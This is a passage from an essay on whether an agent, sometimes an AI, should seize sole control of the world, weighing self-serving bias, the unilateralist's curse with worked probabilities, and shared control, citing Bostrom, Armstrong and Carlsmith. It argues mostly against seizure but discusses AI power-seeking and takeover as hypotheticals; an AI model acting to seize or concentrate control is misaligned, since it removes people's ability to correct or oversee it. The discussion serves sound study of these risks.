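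The first step is the weakest, because the evolutionary story is plausible but the essay doesn't establish it. However, the inference only requires that the bias exists, whatever its origin. Power can also do harm without changing anybody's character. Favouring family is kind when a clerk helps her cousin find work, but corrupt when a head of government fills the ministries with cousins. An AI that doesn't want power could make the same mistake if it had power and kept favouring whoever it was used to helping.

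### Whether it also condemns resistance to a tyrant

A tyrant could quote Yudkowsky's story against every opposition movement, because its revolutionaries also believed that they were resisting corrupt rulers. But the tyrant has a human mind too, so his conviction that the country needs him deserves as little trust as Ruth's conviction that it needs her.

Ruth should separate the belief that he must go from the belief that she must replace him. The bias favours conclusions that benefit the person who draws them, so it mainly casts doubt on her belief that she should take his place. She can check the belief that he must go by asking people who would gain nothing from his fall. On the figures above, her own conviction raises the chance that the plan is good from 5 to 7 per cent. If one unbiased observer independently agrees, the chance rises to about 59 per cent, and if two do, to about 96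 per cent. She might also ask herself whether she would support the revolt just as strongly if someone else were going to take power.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post in praise of people who act alone, mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. None of them became anyone's ruler as a result, so a hidden wish for power is a poor explanation of what they did.

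The inference therefore does not rule out justified resistance, but it weighs heavily against resistance that ends with the leader in sole command. Like any strict rule, it will occasionally forbid something good. Yudkowsky accepts this, just as he accepts that a cautious person will sometimes decline to steal a loaf of bread when the theft would have helped him more than it hurt the merchant.

### The unilateralist's curse

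A group can make too many bids for power even if nobody in it is biased or selfish. Suppose that 20 agents could each seize control and that every seizure would in fact be bad. Each agent wants what is best for everyone but has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that a seizure would be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With one such agent it would be 5 per cent, and with 100 over 99 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this with an auction. If many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the winner is probably someone who overestimated it. Similarly, the agent who acts alone tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few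 could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. She can share information with the others. She can also ask what she would believe if she knew that everyone else had considered the question and decided against acting. Or she can keep her opinion but act as the group decides, for example by accepting a majority vote. They leave open whether the voters should be only those able to act or everyone affected, which would include everyone in the world if the proposal is to control it.

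Most bids for control would fail, so 64 per cent is too high for a real case. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one wrongful success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent. The model also assumes that everyone has the same aim and differs only in judgement, which, as a reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out, fails when people's values differ. Ruth may be keener than everyone else to seize power because she cares more about forests, without having overestimated anything. The others' reluctance then shows that they don't want her to rule, but not that she has misjudged how to save forests.

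An objection in the post itself is that acting alone has often done good, and that people already have plenty of reasons to conform. Bostrom and colleagues grant that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to his colleagues. They suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse could have been useful when everyone was too obedient.

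Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions already correct many individual errors. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug should usually pass it on, because it will be tested for dangers in later trials. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack this protection. Control of the world is an extreme case, since a mistaken ruler could abolish the institutions that would have corrected his errors.

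The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block an action. In a Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If an alliance against a tyrant needs all 20 members, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that it collapses is also 64 per cent.

### Three ways to allow for error

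Ruth might promise to act on the values she would hold after long reflection and with better information. This would correct any mistake she could come to recognise, but her reflection could also be biased, and her conclusions might depend on which books she read first. She can reflect without having control, and if she seizes power first, she may learn too late that she shouldn't have, like Yudkowsky's programmers, and she will have to reflect among people who are afraid to contradict her. Under this proposal, she mostly has to trust her way of revising her values instead of the values themselves. That is still some progress, because other people can inspect her method more easily than her conscience.

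Ruth could instead seek only enough influence to stop anyone, including herself, from making irreversible choices. Carlsmith says that a person trying to keep terrible values out of the future should still leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection. Suppose humanity has to choose between two permanent ways of using other galaxies, and only one of them is any good. It has a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly now and a 90 per cent chance after a century of thought. Waiting is better if it loses less than a third of what is at stake, and Ruth can see that without knowing which choice is right.

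This plan relies on fewer of her opinions, so it avoids much of the problem. But the influence that counts as "enough" can grow until it hardly differs from control, as it does if she must be able to block every rival. Keeping one option open can also close others. If she preserves a forest, nobody can farm the land under it, and people who die of malaria while she reflects have no options left. The plan is most convincing if she seeks only the power to block a few irreversible decisions, a power that several parties can hold at once.

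Sharing control gives other people a chance to notice Ruth's mistakes. The table uses the same 20 agents, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a plan, whether the plan is good or bad.

| How many must agree before anyone acts | Chance that a bad plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 11 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
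| All 20 | Almost 0 | 64% |

A majority does extremely well here because the errors are independent. Real people read the same newspapers and grow up with the same prejudices, so their errors can be correlated. If there is a 3 per cent chance that all 20 share a mistake, no voting rule can bring the chance of error below 3 per cent.

Sharing power among agents with bad values doesn't achieve much either. Carlsmith imagines a world of competing machines that want staples or thumb-tacks, which might be better than a world with only one of them, but perhaps not by much. He concludes that good agents need enough strength to protect themselves, but don't need to be dictators. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that an agent's long-term aims have to be exactly right only if it will pursue them extremely hard and accept no correction. He doesn't think even a perfectly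 benevolent AI dictator would be clearly ideal.

In the forest example, neighbours who could stop the planner when it began clearing the old groves would have kept the forest's worth at 0.16. Sharing control in this way avoids the problem when others can see the damage in time and still have the power to act, but not when they have the same blind spot as the planner.

### Doubting oneself and doubting others

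Self-doubt makes control worth less to Ruth than she first thought. Let r be the chance that her rule would be as good for the forests as she expects, and suppose that otherwise it would be worth nothing. A bid with a 40 per cent chance of success is then worth

0.40 × r + 0.60 × 0.30,

which is more than the 0.50 she gets from nature reserves only if r is above 0.80. Even if success were certain, r would have to be above 0.50. The reserves lose less from her doubts, because a mistake in managing one valley does limited damage and others can put it right.

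The same doubts count against every other human who might rule. They count less against leaving power where it is, because if Ruth declines control, it normally stays divided among billions of people. She can be safe among those people without sharing their values. One reader of *An even deeper atheism* observed that ordinary population growth adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces each person's share of power, yet few of us think we would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion. This comparison assumes that the newcomers live under the same laws and don't unite against everyone else.

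If somebody will control the world whatever an agent does, her doubts apply to both her and her rival, so they partly cancel out. Suppose she gives herself an 80 per cent chance of ruling well and her rival 60 per cent. If people in her position usually overrate themselves by 20 percentage points, she has no advantage, and she should look hard for an alliance that would stop them both. But if her rival has a record of massacres, her doubts about her own character are no reason to think better of his.

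Some agents also doubt themselves less than others. If 19 of the 20 agents read these arguments and give up all their influence, the twentieth, who has never doubted himself, will find it easier to take control. The other 19 can instead decline to rule but keep enough combined influence to stop him.
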